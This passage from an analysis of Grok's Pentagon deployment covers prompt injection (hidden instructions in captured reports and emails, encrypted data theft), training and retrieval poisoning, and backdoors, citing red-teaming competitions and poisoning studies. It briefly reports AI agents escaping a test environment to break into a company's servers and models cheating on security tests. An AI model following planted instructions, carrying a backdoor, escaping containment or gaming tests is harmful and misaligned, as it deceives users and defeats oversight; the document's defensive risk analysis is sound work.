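If the foreign army had lied in the report instead, the lie would be on the page, where the analyst could compare it with other sources. An injection makes the summary differ from the document, which may be entirely accurate, so an adversary could add hidden instructions to genuine papers that its own staff still need to use.

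### When the model can search files or send messages

If Grok can read only the uploaded file, the damage is one bad summary. If it can also search the network, the hidden paragraph could direct it to other reports on the same brigade and have it describe them as unreliable. If it can edit records or send messages, it could change a database entry or forward the poisoned text to a colleague whose own AI assistant then reads it. Researchers have already built injections that spread between AI agents in this way, according to Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

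Their study describes a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. One of its scenarios closely resembles the captured report. A user asks an AI assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the assistant does both, and the user sees a normal-looking list of emails. Participants had to cause the harm and conceal the attack from the user.

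Attackers can also use injection to steal data. A researcher who found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant told the company in 2025 that attackers might be able to trick the assistant into revealing sensitive data, including emails, Defense News reported. Microsoft responded that its security team continuously tries to hack Copilot, blocks users who exploit flaws and monitors the chatbot for abnormal behavior. In August 2026, other researchers got the business version of Copilot to leak a password from a user's inbox, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026).

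An isolated network blocks the outside connection that such theft needs, but an injection on SIPRNet could still move secrets to an unauthorized person or the wrong folder within the network.

### What SplxAI found in 2025

On July 14, 2025, the day xAI announced Grok for Government and won a Pentagon contract, the AI security company SplxAI published the results of more than 1,000 attack scenarios against Grok 4. SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025) compares three setups. The first had no system prompt, meaning no standing instructions from the operator. The second had short instructions like those an ordinary software company might write for a customer finance chatbot. In the third, SplxAI's own software had repeatedly rewritten the instructions in response to failures. Higher scores are better, and "business" measures whether the chatbot kept to its assigned job.

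| Model and instructions | Security | Safety | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 33.78 | 18.04 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4, none | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4, basic | 90.74 | 98.81 | 86.18 |
| Grok 4, hardened | 93.60 | 100.00 | 98.20 |

Without instructions, Grok 4 failed to resist more than 99 percent of the injection attempts. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* summed up the result as "bring your own security." The improvement with basic instructions matters more for the Pentagon, which would be unlikely to run Grok without any. If the security score is the share of attacks that failed, about one in eleven still succeeded despite those instructions.

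The tests have serious gaps. SplxAI published no score for GPT-4o with instructions, so the table can't show whether Grok was worse than GPT-4o in normal use. Many of the attacks seem to have come through the user's own messages, which makes them closer to jailbreaks than to a poisoned document. SplxAI also sells the hardening software, and it kept rewriting the instructions until the model resisted the original attacks. The last row is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would resist attacks the software hadn't seen.

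A model that depends so heavily on its operator's instructions is only as safe as those instructions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported that the newer model followed system prompts better and, as a side effect, was more vulnerable to ones that encouraged misuse. With such a prompt in place, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32 percent of audit scenarios, compared with 16 percent for Grok 4. This makes it more important to control which administrators can edit the system prompt on a Pentagon network.

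### Grok and its rivals in 2026

The best public comparison that includes Grok is the Gray Swan competition, whose results came out in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios where an AI agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

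Grok 4 resisted the attacks fairly well. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model, the Claude family resisted best, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models. Amazon's models and those with freely downloadable weights were generally weaker. Grok 4 also resisted better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model from the family the Pentagon chose first for GenAI.mil. This is evidence that Grok 4, at least, is not unusually easy to hijack.

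The results for later versions are less reassuring. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a test the company uses, AgentDojo, in which malicious tools and users try to divert the model from its task to something like sending email or leaking private data. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reports that these attacks succeeded 5 percent of the time when the model reasoned before answering and 1 percent when it did not. By April 2026, xAI reported 33 percent for Grok 4.20. The company didn't explain the increase. Grok's greater readiness to follow instructions may have caused it, or xAI may have changed how it ran the test.

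xAI then stopped giving the figure. The robustness section of the Grok 4.5 card, from July, covers only jailbreaks, and so does the one in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August. That left no published injection rate for either of the two models that came out shortly before Grok reached GenAI.mil. Other companies disclose little as well. Google and Meta leave the number out of their model cards, and OpenAI gave a single robustness score for GPT-5.5, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

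Anthropic publishes the most prompt injection results, including results for its competitors. In the July figures Schneier quotes, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5 percent against Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller GPT-5.6 models did worse, at 30.4 and 43.9 percent. Schneier gives no figure for Grok. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but Gray Swan built the test, and Claude had also come first in the open competition.

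Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, ten would succeed about 38 percent of the time and a hundred more than 99 percent. The real figures are lower, presumably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. The Pentagon therefore can't infer from an average how safe a particular task is, such as summarizing foreign documents.

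Researchers at the security company Adversa AI (2026) found that encrypted malicious instructions could get past Grok's safeguards and make it give up a user's chats and other personal information. They told xAI in June and could still reproduce the attack on August 19, twelve days before Grok went live on GenAI.mil. Nobody has shown that the government version had the flaw, and an isolated network would block the theft. The same attack worked on Gemini, but much less often by August than in June, which suggests that xAI was slower than Google to respond. In December 2024, a researcher who had reported several earlier injection flaws in Grok complained that xAI closed every report as "Informational" (quoted by Willison in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*).

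### How far the defenses help

**Separating trusted from untrusted text** addresses the problem most directly. Some developers train models to treat instructions in documents as untrusted. Microsoft marks untrusted text with a technique called spotlighting and has developed FIDES, a system that controls the flow of information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Systems like FIDES track where each piece of data came from and use ordinary software outside the model to block actions that depend on an untrusted source.

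Training models to resist injections has had widely varying results. The attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. But Meta's SecAlign, which was trained specifically to resist injections, was among the weaker models in the Gray Swan competition. Controlling the flow of information is a more dependable way to protect a model's actions, but it can't protect a summary of the captured report, because any summary has to depend on the untrusted document.

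**Limiting permissions** doesn't stop an injection, but it reduces the harm. The Army has spent at least $11 million on Ask Sage, a tool that lets users restrict which Army data a model can access. Caspi, who recommends this approach, told Defense News that a hijacked model there would be like an insider who can't leave one room. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a tightly constrained coding environment, but that in a more open environment without safeguards, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. Limiting permissions is difficult for the Pentagon because Hegseth wants to give models more data, and a hijacker can use every permission that makes an agent useful.

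**Filtering** means scanning what goes into or comes out of the model for signs of an attack. Meta's filters cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6 to 1.75 percent, according to VentureBeat. Safeguards helped much less for Opus 4.6 in the open environment, lowering the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent, probably because a filter that catches nine attacks in ten doesn't stop someone who can keep trying. Dziemian and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which attackers got past several defenses with reported attack success rates of zero by adapting to them. The encrypted attack on Grok exploits another weakness of filters, which may not recognize an instruction until the model has decrypted it.

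**Human approval** works best for actions. An officer who has to confirm each outgoing message can stop one that makes no sense. None of these evaluations measured how often people would do so, and the Gray Swan attacks succeeded only if the agent's final answer looked innocent. A user could inspect the full log of the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to check effectively. Approval also does little for a summary, because someone who hasn't read the original can't see what was left out.

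Simpler precautions may help more with the captured report. A program could flag white or tiny text before the model reads it, though the author could then put the instruction in plain view, perhaps in an appendix nobody reads. Generating the summary again might also expose the attack, because the same injection often failed on a second try in the competition.

### How much of the risk belongs to Grok

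Every current language model is vulnerable to prompt injection. One attack template, which presented the task as a simulation, worked with minor changes on nine of the competition's models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an analysis of the same data by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses the models share in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded against each of the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. Checking a document with Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok is therefore weaker protection than it seems, because one hidden paragraph might fool all three, and their agreement would make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer.

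Attack success rates in the competition differed by a factor of 17 between the best and worst models, so the choice of supplier could matter a lot. If an adversary planted hidden instructions in 1,000 documents that American analysts will summarize, about five attacks would succeed at a rate of 0.5 percent, and 85 would at 8.5 percent. These rates are probably too high for a classified network, because competitors could see the conversation they were attacking and got immediate feedback, while a foreign service wouldn't know the analyst's request or learn whether the attack had worked. But it could practice for months on the public version of Grok, as it could with any commercial model.

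On this evidence, the first premise holds for Grok, but mostly because it holds for its competitors too. Grok 4 performed respectably, and the only evidence that later versions are worse is one unexplained result from xAI and one flaw that went unfixed over the summer. The evidence that Grok is weaker than Claude is stronger than the evidence that it is weaker than ChatGPT or Gemini. Barring Claude, the most resistant model family in both sets of tests, may therefore have increased the risk of injection on the Pentagon's classified networks more than choosing Grok over another replacement did.

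The government could run its own test instead of relying on xAI's figures. CAISI has the full set of competition attacks and could run them against the exact version of Grok that the Pentagon uses, with the Pentagon's own instructions and filters in place.

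## Data poisoning: corrupting what a model learns or looks up

An adversary can also mislead Grok through data poisoning, which means planting falsehoods in the material it learns from or consults. For example, the adversary might circulate five reports that place a brigade in the wrong town, which Grok then repeats. In a prompt injection, a captured report would instead contain a hidden command telling Grok to leave the brigade out. A filter that looks for commands can't catch the five false reports, because they don't contain any.

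### Where the bad data gets in

The original training data comes mostly from the public web, so anyone who can publish there can try to poison it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a comment planted under a web page would enter a model's training data. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages and found comment sections on 3.4 percent. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments remained after the page was converted to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 percent, or one page in 750. The true rate for Grok could be higher or lower, because the researchers posted nothing on real sites and tested only one openly published set of filters.

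Poison in the training data can last as long as the model does, and the developer may have to train a new model from scratch to remove it. It is also the hardest kind to find, because nobody can read billions of pages and only xAI could search the ones it used to train Grok.

Developers can also train a finished model further on military material. xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) promises "government-optimized foundation models" for classified work but doesn't mention what data they would be trained on. Far fewer people could poison this stage, mainly the staff and contractors who write, choose or label the examples. In Small Wars Journal, Pleasants also lists outside labeling services and compromised model repositories as routes for attack. The poison lasts until xAI or the Pentagon replaces that version, and it comes back if they train the next one on the same examples.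 Investigators have a better chance of finding it, since the data set is much smaller and somebody should know who supplied each part.

An attacker can also poison the documents or feeds that Grok consults when it answers. Anyone who can add to the collection can do this, and according to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the planted material can keep affecting answers across many queries and sessions. This is the easiest kind of poison to find if the software lists the documents behind each answer and the reader opens them. Deleting the planted document stops it from affecting new answers, but doesn't correct the briefings that staff have already written from it.

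### Backdoors and why tests miss them

A backdoor is behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen trigger. A poisoned model might summarize shipping reports accurately, except that it leaves out any submarines when a report names one particular port.

Testers can easily miss this because they don't know the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one in a million ordinary requests, a tester who tries 10,000 requests has about a 1 percent chance of including it, and would still have to notice that the summary left out a submarine. But if each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users made one request a day, the trigger would come up nearly twice a day.

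Scores on general tests don't help detect poisoning either. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared deliberately poisoned models with clean ones. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3 percent.

Researchers are working on ways to search for backdoors directly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research toward a practical scanner for models whose weights anyone can download. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model deliberately built with a backdoor and found words that resembled the trigger, such as "deploy," although none of them set it off. Such words would give an investigator a useful clue, but not proof. The Pentagon could try these methods on Grok only if its agreement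 with xAI lets it examine the weights.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that an attacker does not need to control a fixed share of a model's training data to corrupt it, at least for simple backdoors. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need a share such as 0.1 percent, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text.

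In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

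With 250 documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may explain why the additional clean text they see didn't dilute the poison's effect.

The team found the same pattern when it trained finished models further. It taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. If the Pentagon trained Grok on military data, it couldn't count on a large amount of good data to offset a little bad data.

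The result has serious limits as evidence about Grok. An analyst would spot gibberish at once, and Anthropic itself describes the backdoors it tested as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors." Grok also has far more than 13 billion weights. The team didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in a related experiment with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about stealing data, a much more complex behavior than producing gibberish. The study shows that a huge training set is poor protection, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages could make Grok hide specific information, such as the presence of a submarine.

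### What researchers added in 2026

Two studies from 2026 tested whether poison survives later training, and their results point in different directions.

Graf and colleagues planted comments that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of small models. When 0.1 percent of the data was poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion weights) preferred the favored company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary instruction training, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The effect faded more in larger models, with the smallest keeping about 40 percent of it and the two largest keeping less than 15 percent.

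Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in an agent that types commands on a computer. A trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. The backdoor survived three stages of clean training and was stronger in larger models. In 32 attempts at each test prompt, the smallest model, with 600 million weights, gave the malicious command at least once on 13.1 percent of prompts. The largest, with 4 billion weights, did so on 92.7 percent.

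The format of the poisoned text may explain part of the difference. Hu and colleagues got their best results from ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair. When they planted sample conversations instead, the largest model's rate was only 3.2 percent. Instruction training may also be more likely to weaken a general preference, which affects many answers, than a rule that applies only when a rare trigger appears.

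The strong result required poisoning 0.1 percent of the training data, or about 500,000 documents by the researchers' figures. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a different, weaker trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4 percent of prompts. At Graf and colleagues' rate of one page in 750, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 comments, but nearly 400 million to plant 500,000. Even 190,000 pages may be too few, since the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens.

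The choice of trigger matters most for classified networks. Hu and colleagues used folder names containing "anthropic," which could occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would never need access to those computers. Isolating the network would have stopped this attack, because the agent couldn't have downloaded the program, but it wouldn't stop a backdoor that only changes what a summary includes. Pentagon staff would bring that backdoor in with the model, and a trigger such as the name of a port would already be in the files.

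### Poisoning a document collection

Poisoning a collection of documents takes far less material. When a user asks a question, the search software scores each document by how closely it resembles the question and passes the best few matches to the model. In an experiment called PoisonedRAG, which *TRIS* (2026) describes, Zou and colleagues wrote documents in two parts. One part resembled the question, so the search would rank the document highly, and the other supported the attacker's answer. With five such documents per question, the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

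*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) isolates the search step, where a planted document can displace genuine evidence before the model reads anything. If the search software passes five documents to the model and all five are planted, even a careful model has no genuine evidence to work from. A better model than Grok would help only if it had reason to doubt all five.

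The attacker has to guess the question and get documents into the collection. Guessing is fairly easy in military matters, since an adversary knows that American analysts will ask where its brigades are, but getting documents in is harder. *ShieldRAG* (2026) describes the threat as realistic for open or weakly governed sources that accept material from outside. A folder of intercepted messages and foreign news fits that description whatever the network's classification, unlike a folder of Pentagon regulations on SIPRNet.

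### Grok's link to X

Anyone can post on X, and a government can run thousands of accounts there. Lawfare notes that Musk marketed Grok to the public by promoting its real-time access to X's data. In December 2025, the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* promised Pentagon staff "real‑time global insights from the X platform" and called this "a decisive information advantage."

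People often post about an explosion or a blocked road before any official report exists, so intelligence analysts already read social media. If twelve accounts opened last week falsely report a collapsed bridge, an analyst who reads the posts can see how new the accounts are, but a summary from Grok might mention only "multiple local reports." If the false reports delay a convoy by six hours, the harm is done before X deletes the accounts the next day, and the deletion makes the episode harder to investigate.

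It isn't clear who in the Pentagon has this link. The December promise applied to the unclassified portal, GenAI.mil. When Grok went live there, the Department of War listed its features, including reasoning modes, projects and reusable "playbooks," but did not mention X. The department may have dropped the link or left it out of the announcement.

Even less is publicly known about classified networks. In its December statement, xAI promised to bring "real-time insights directly to the warfighter" and to provide models for classified work, but it didn't say whether those models would get the insights. Grok on SIPRNet couldn't search X live. The Pentagon could copy posts onto the network in batches, as it does with other outside material, but neither it nor xAI has announced such a feed.

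Cutting the link wouldn't remove all of X's influence, because xAI has also trained Grok on public posts, and whatever the model learned from them stays in its weights on any network. But a false post in the training data is less useful to an attacker than one in a live feed, because it reaches the model months later and its effect is diluted by a vast amount of other text.

### Whether Grok is easier to poison than other models

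The claim that Grok is unusually easy to poison comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (February 27, 2026). In it, unnamed people who had reviewed Grok for the government said recent testing showed it was "more susceptible than other models to 'data poisoning.'" The newspaper explained the term as manipulated, biased or inaccurate data corrupting "the underlying data sets." Musk and xAI didn't respond to its requests for comment.

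That explanation describes only what happens to the data, and bad data corrupts a data set whichever company uses it. One model is more susceptible than another only if the same bad data changes its answers more. Other accounts were also imprecise. Wilkins, in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*, described poisoning as new information that leads a model to corrupt its own training data, which a model in ordinary use doesn't do. Public Citizen's phrase, susceptibility to manipulation, also covers flattery and jailbreaks.

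The reviewers could have meant several things:

- Grok picks up false beliefs or backdoors from fewer planted training documents than its rivals do.
- Grok repeats planted material more readily when it finds it in a document or feed.
- Grok gives in more easily when a user makes a biased or false statement. This is usually called sycophancy, and it isn't poisoning.
- Grok isn't weaker than other models, but it takes in more bad data because of its link to X.

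A reviewer would find it very hard to establish the first of these, because that would require training copies of Grok and its rivals on the same poisoned data, which only the companies can do. A reviewer could run a more limited test if a company lets customers train its model further, as OpenAI did for the GPT-3.5 experiments in the 250-document study. Testing the second and third requires only ordinary access, so the reviewers more likely tested those. The third would also fit the General Services Administration's reported view of Grok as sycophantic.

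A proper test would give each model the same questions and the same document collection, first clean and then with planted documents, and compare how often the model gave the attacker's answer. Suppose Grok gave that answer to 50 of 1,000 questions with the clean collection and 400 with the poisoned one, while a rival went from 20 to 300. The increases would be 35 and 28 percentage points, so Grok would be somewhat more susceptible. Testers should repeat this with one, five and twenty planted documents, since a model that resists one might not resist five.

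They should also plant some documents that are surprising but true. A model that ignored every new document would look resistant to poisoning, but it would be useless to an analyst whose latest report contradicts the older ones.

The government has published no test of this kind for Grok. In a March 15 letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren's office (2026) quoted the claim and asked what safeguards the Pentagon had against data poisoning. The claim is plausible, especially if it means that Grok takes in more bad data, and it came from people who had seen the tests. But it is secondhand, doesn't specify the kind of poisoning, and concerns versions of Grok that predate its launch on GenAI.mil by at least six months. It adds a little to the case against Grok in particular. There is much better evidence that any model on these networks could be poisoned.

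### Defenses

The most basic defense is to track where data came from. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers separate comments from the main text of a page, give less weight to sites where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page over time to see what strangers have added. Pleasants wants military suppliers to provide a verifiable chain of custody for training data and weights. That standard would be hard for xAI to meet. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue Grok during the Biden administration partly because the sources of its training data were hard to track.

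Filtering out bad documents is less promising, because the number that gets through may matter more than the share. If an adversary plants 25,000 documents and a filter removes 99 percent of them, 250 remain. Poisoned documents written in ordinary prose are also hard for a filter to detect.

The Pentagon could freeze a version of Grok after testing it, then use a digital fingerprint of the files to check whether anybody had altered them on the way to the classified network. Freezing wouldn't remove a backdoor already in the model, but it would prevent updates from introducing new poisoning until testers had asked the old and new versions the same questions and investigated any unexpected changes. Freezing conflicts with Hegseth's order to field the latest models within 30 days of release. The Pentagon could reasonably follow that order on the unclassified portal and update the classified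 networks more slowly.

Controlling the document collections should be the cheapest improvement. Administrators can restrict who adds files, record who added each one, and keep captured or foreign material apart from the department's own records. The search software could also treat five reports from the same origin as one source. Analysts could still use foreign documents, but these measures require careful labeling, which Hegseth's deadlines for opening up data may discourage.

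For agents, Hu and colleagues favor checking each command before it runs, because nobody can guarantee that training data is clean. As with prompt injection, these checks don't catch a corrupted summary, because a summary doesn't run any commands.

Comparing models helps when only one of them has been poisoned. If posts on X have skewed Grok's answers about a conflict, comparing them with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT might well reveal the problem, because those models learned from a different mix of sources. Comparison helps less against planted files that all three models read. Staff would also have to compare answers on their real work, since a backdoor won't show up in a set of test questions that lacks its trigger.

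## xAI's small safety team and what its size shows

The small size of xAI's safety team, the second premise of the Cybernews argument, matters more because several defenses against poisoning depend on the company.

### What reporters learned about the team

CNN published the original news report in early January 2026, shortly before Hegseth's speech. Gold's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* called the safety team "already small compared to its competitors" and named three people who had recently announced their departures. Vincent Stark was head of product safety, Norman Mu led the post-training and reasoning safety team, and Alex Chen led post-training work on Grok's personality and behavior. Post-training is the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Gold gave no headcount, so in January the claim that the team was small rested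 on that description and the three departures.

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February Washington Post article by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites two people who said xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as people using Grok to build cyberweapons. The three departures do not show that nobody was left on the team, because the Post described the leaders of product safety and model behavior separately from it. The figure is also for 2025, well before Grok reached GenAI.mil.

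More people left in February. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure a day after another co-founder, Tony Wu, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Ha (2026), in *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*, counted at least 11 engineers who announced that week that they were leaving too. Ba thanked Musk and said he would stay close as a friend of the team, so his exit is not evidence of a quarrel over safety.

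Former employees gave The Verge a much harsher account. One said in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* that "safety is a dead org at xAI," and that the company had let the safety team go and kept little or no safety review. Futurism's *Safety Last* also repeats the claim that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company." Ha notes that The Verge had two such sources, at least one of whom had left before the February wave. They were unnamed and had reasons to be bitter, but their account is consistent with the Post's figure and what CNN's sources said about Musk.

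Musk presented some of the exits as a reorganization to "improve speed of execution," according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. He answered the charge that he had dismantled the safety team by saying that everyone's job is safety, the remark used as the title of MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026).

This reply has some merit. The engineers who train a model affect its safety more than a separate department that reviews it afterward, and a department without authority can achieve little. But companies that make safety everyone's job usually hold someone accountable for it too. When a duty belongs to everyone, people are likely to have trouble finding out whom to contact. Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety staff at X had this trouble when they tried to bring concerns to xAI.

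Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about safety and that xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present the issue to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). If true, his allegations raise another doubt about how xAI handles safety concerns.

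xAI did try to rebuild. After the scandal over sexualized images, it advertised new safety jobs and tried to recruit more people to the AI safety team. One advertisement was for someone to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children. Those are serious problems on X, but such a hire would do little to protect an analyst on SIPRNet from a forged report.

### What the team would do for a classified network

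Before release, a safety team tries to make the model fail. It might ask for nerve gas recipes, hide instructions in documents, or give an agent a task it can finish only by breaking a rule. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could help people with little expertise carry out the main steps of a biological attack. The company ran its final tests on the version it released but did not test for chemical risks, so a bigger team doesn't guarantee full coverage.

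The nerve gas test matters less on a classified network than the tests with hidden instructions and rule-breaking agents. A small team that spent its time on the public's misuse of Grok could leave the Pentagon's main problems untested.

The team also builds guardrails. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that guardrails slow down responses, require more computing and sometimes block harmless requests. A filter for sexualized images is worth these drawbacks on X but would hardly matter for intelligence reports. A guardrail that stops an agent from deleting records would be worth having in both settings.

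Customers can learn which tests a developer ran and how the model did from published safety reports, usually called model cards or system cards. The Pentagon depends less on these reports than an ordinary customer does because it could ask xAI for the results privately, but xAI can only share results from tests that somebody has run.

The safety team's small size may hurt most after release, when the team investigates incidents. Millions of people on X see Grok's mistakes and complain within minutes, but only cleared staff would see them on SIPRNet, and xAI's engineers might have no access to the logs. Someone with a clearance would have to reproduce the fault, describe it without revealing secrets and wait for a corrected version. If xAI has two people who can do that work and both are busy with a scandal on X, the Pentagon would have to wait until one of them is free.

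### How much headcount can show

Team size matters most when a company releases models quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that thoroughly testing one new model takes one person 40 weeks. If the work could be divided perfectly, three people would need about 13 weeks and thirty would need less than two. xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, Grok 4.6 in August and Grok 4.7 in September. At that rate, a team of three could not have tested all of them thoroughly in that time, and Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days of release leaves the Pentagon little time to do the remaining testing itself.

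But the count leaves out many people whose work affects safety. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that xAI's human data team includes hundreds of experts who train Grok in subjects from finance to science. People who correct Grok's answers on logistics or chemistry may do more for its accuracy than another safety researcher would.

The safety staff's work depends on their managers. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, xAI at first told staff to skip sexual material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it, then dropped that rule by the summer of 2025. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce illegal images. Gold's source said that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and complained about restrictions on Grok's image generator at a meeting around the time the three safety leaders left.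 On this evidence, xAI had people who saw the problem, but their managers wanted something else, so hiring more safety researchers might only have led to more warnings.

Large safety teams fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute said that every model it tested had sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6 percent of the time.

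A small safety team is a reason to suspect a product and test it. Once someone has tested a version of Grok, the size of xAI's team adds little about the safety of that version. It still helps predict how well xAI will handle later versions, and the Pentagon has committed itself to a long series of them.

### What Grok's record adds

Some of the more direct evidence predates the Pentagon's first contract with xAI. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Babuschkin said that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, that Musk was not involved, and that "the system is working as it should."

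Users caught the change because xAI let them read Grok's standing instructions. But one employee had been able to make it without anyone at the company stopping him, and a foreign intelligence service would like to insert the same kind of instruction to ignore certain sources. On a classified network, the public couldn't read the instructions, so the Pentagon would need its own reviewers.

In the second and worse episode, on July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X after xAI changed the instructions for the version that answers posts there. xAI said it had instructed Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people, and that this led Grok to echo extremist users. The instructions were live for about 16 hours. xAI apologized and said that the underlying model was not the cause.

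If that account is right, the fault was in xAI's release process, not in Grok's weights. Two people with a few hundred hostile test posts could probably have found the problem in an afternoon. The incident is better evidence for the second premise than any headcount, because it shows that xAI released a dangerous change untested or after a poor test. It also shows how far a few sentences of instructions can change Grok's behavior, though it doesn't fully apply to the Pentagon, whose administrators can write their own instructions and leave them unchanged.

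xAI released Grok 4 the next day with no safety report at all, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. The company won its Pentagon contract on July 14, and xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated August 20. A missing report doesn't prove that xAI skipped the tests. It does mean that outsiders couldn't check its work during the weeks when the model was newest and least familiar.

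xAI later produced these documents more regularly. Mu wrote in his farewell post that his team had produced the company's first risk management framework, model cards and rounds of safety training, which is a lot for a handful of people. xAI continued to produce model cards after he and Ba left. In April 2026, it assessed Grok 4.20 for malicious use and loss of control, and for whether it could help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This was two months after the "dead org" remark, so someone was evidently still testing models, and the remark was at least an exaggeration by then.

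Most of these tests measure how a malicious user could misuse Grok. A military customer has more reason to worry about prompt injection, in which malicious instructions in a document make Grok act against a well-meaning user's interests. xAI stopped publishing its prompt injection rate after Grok 4.20.

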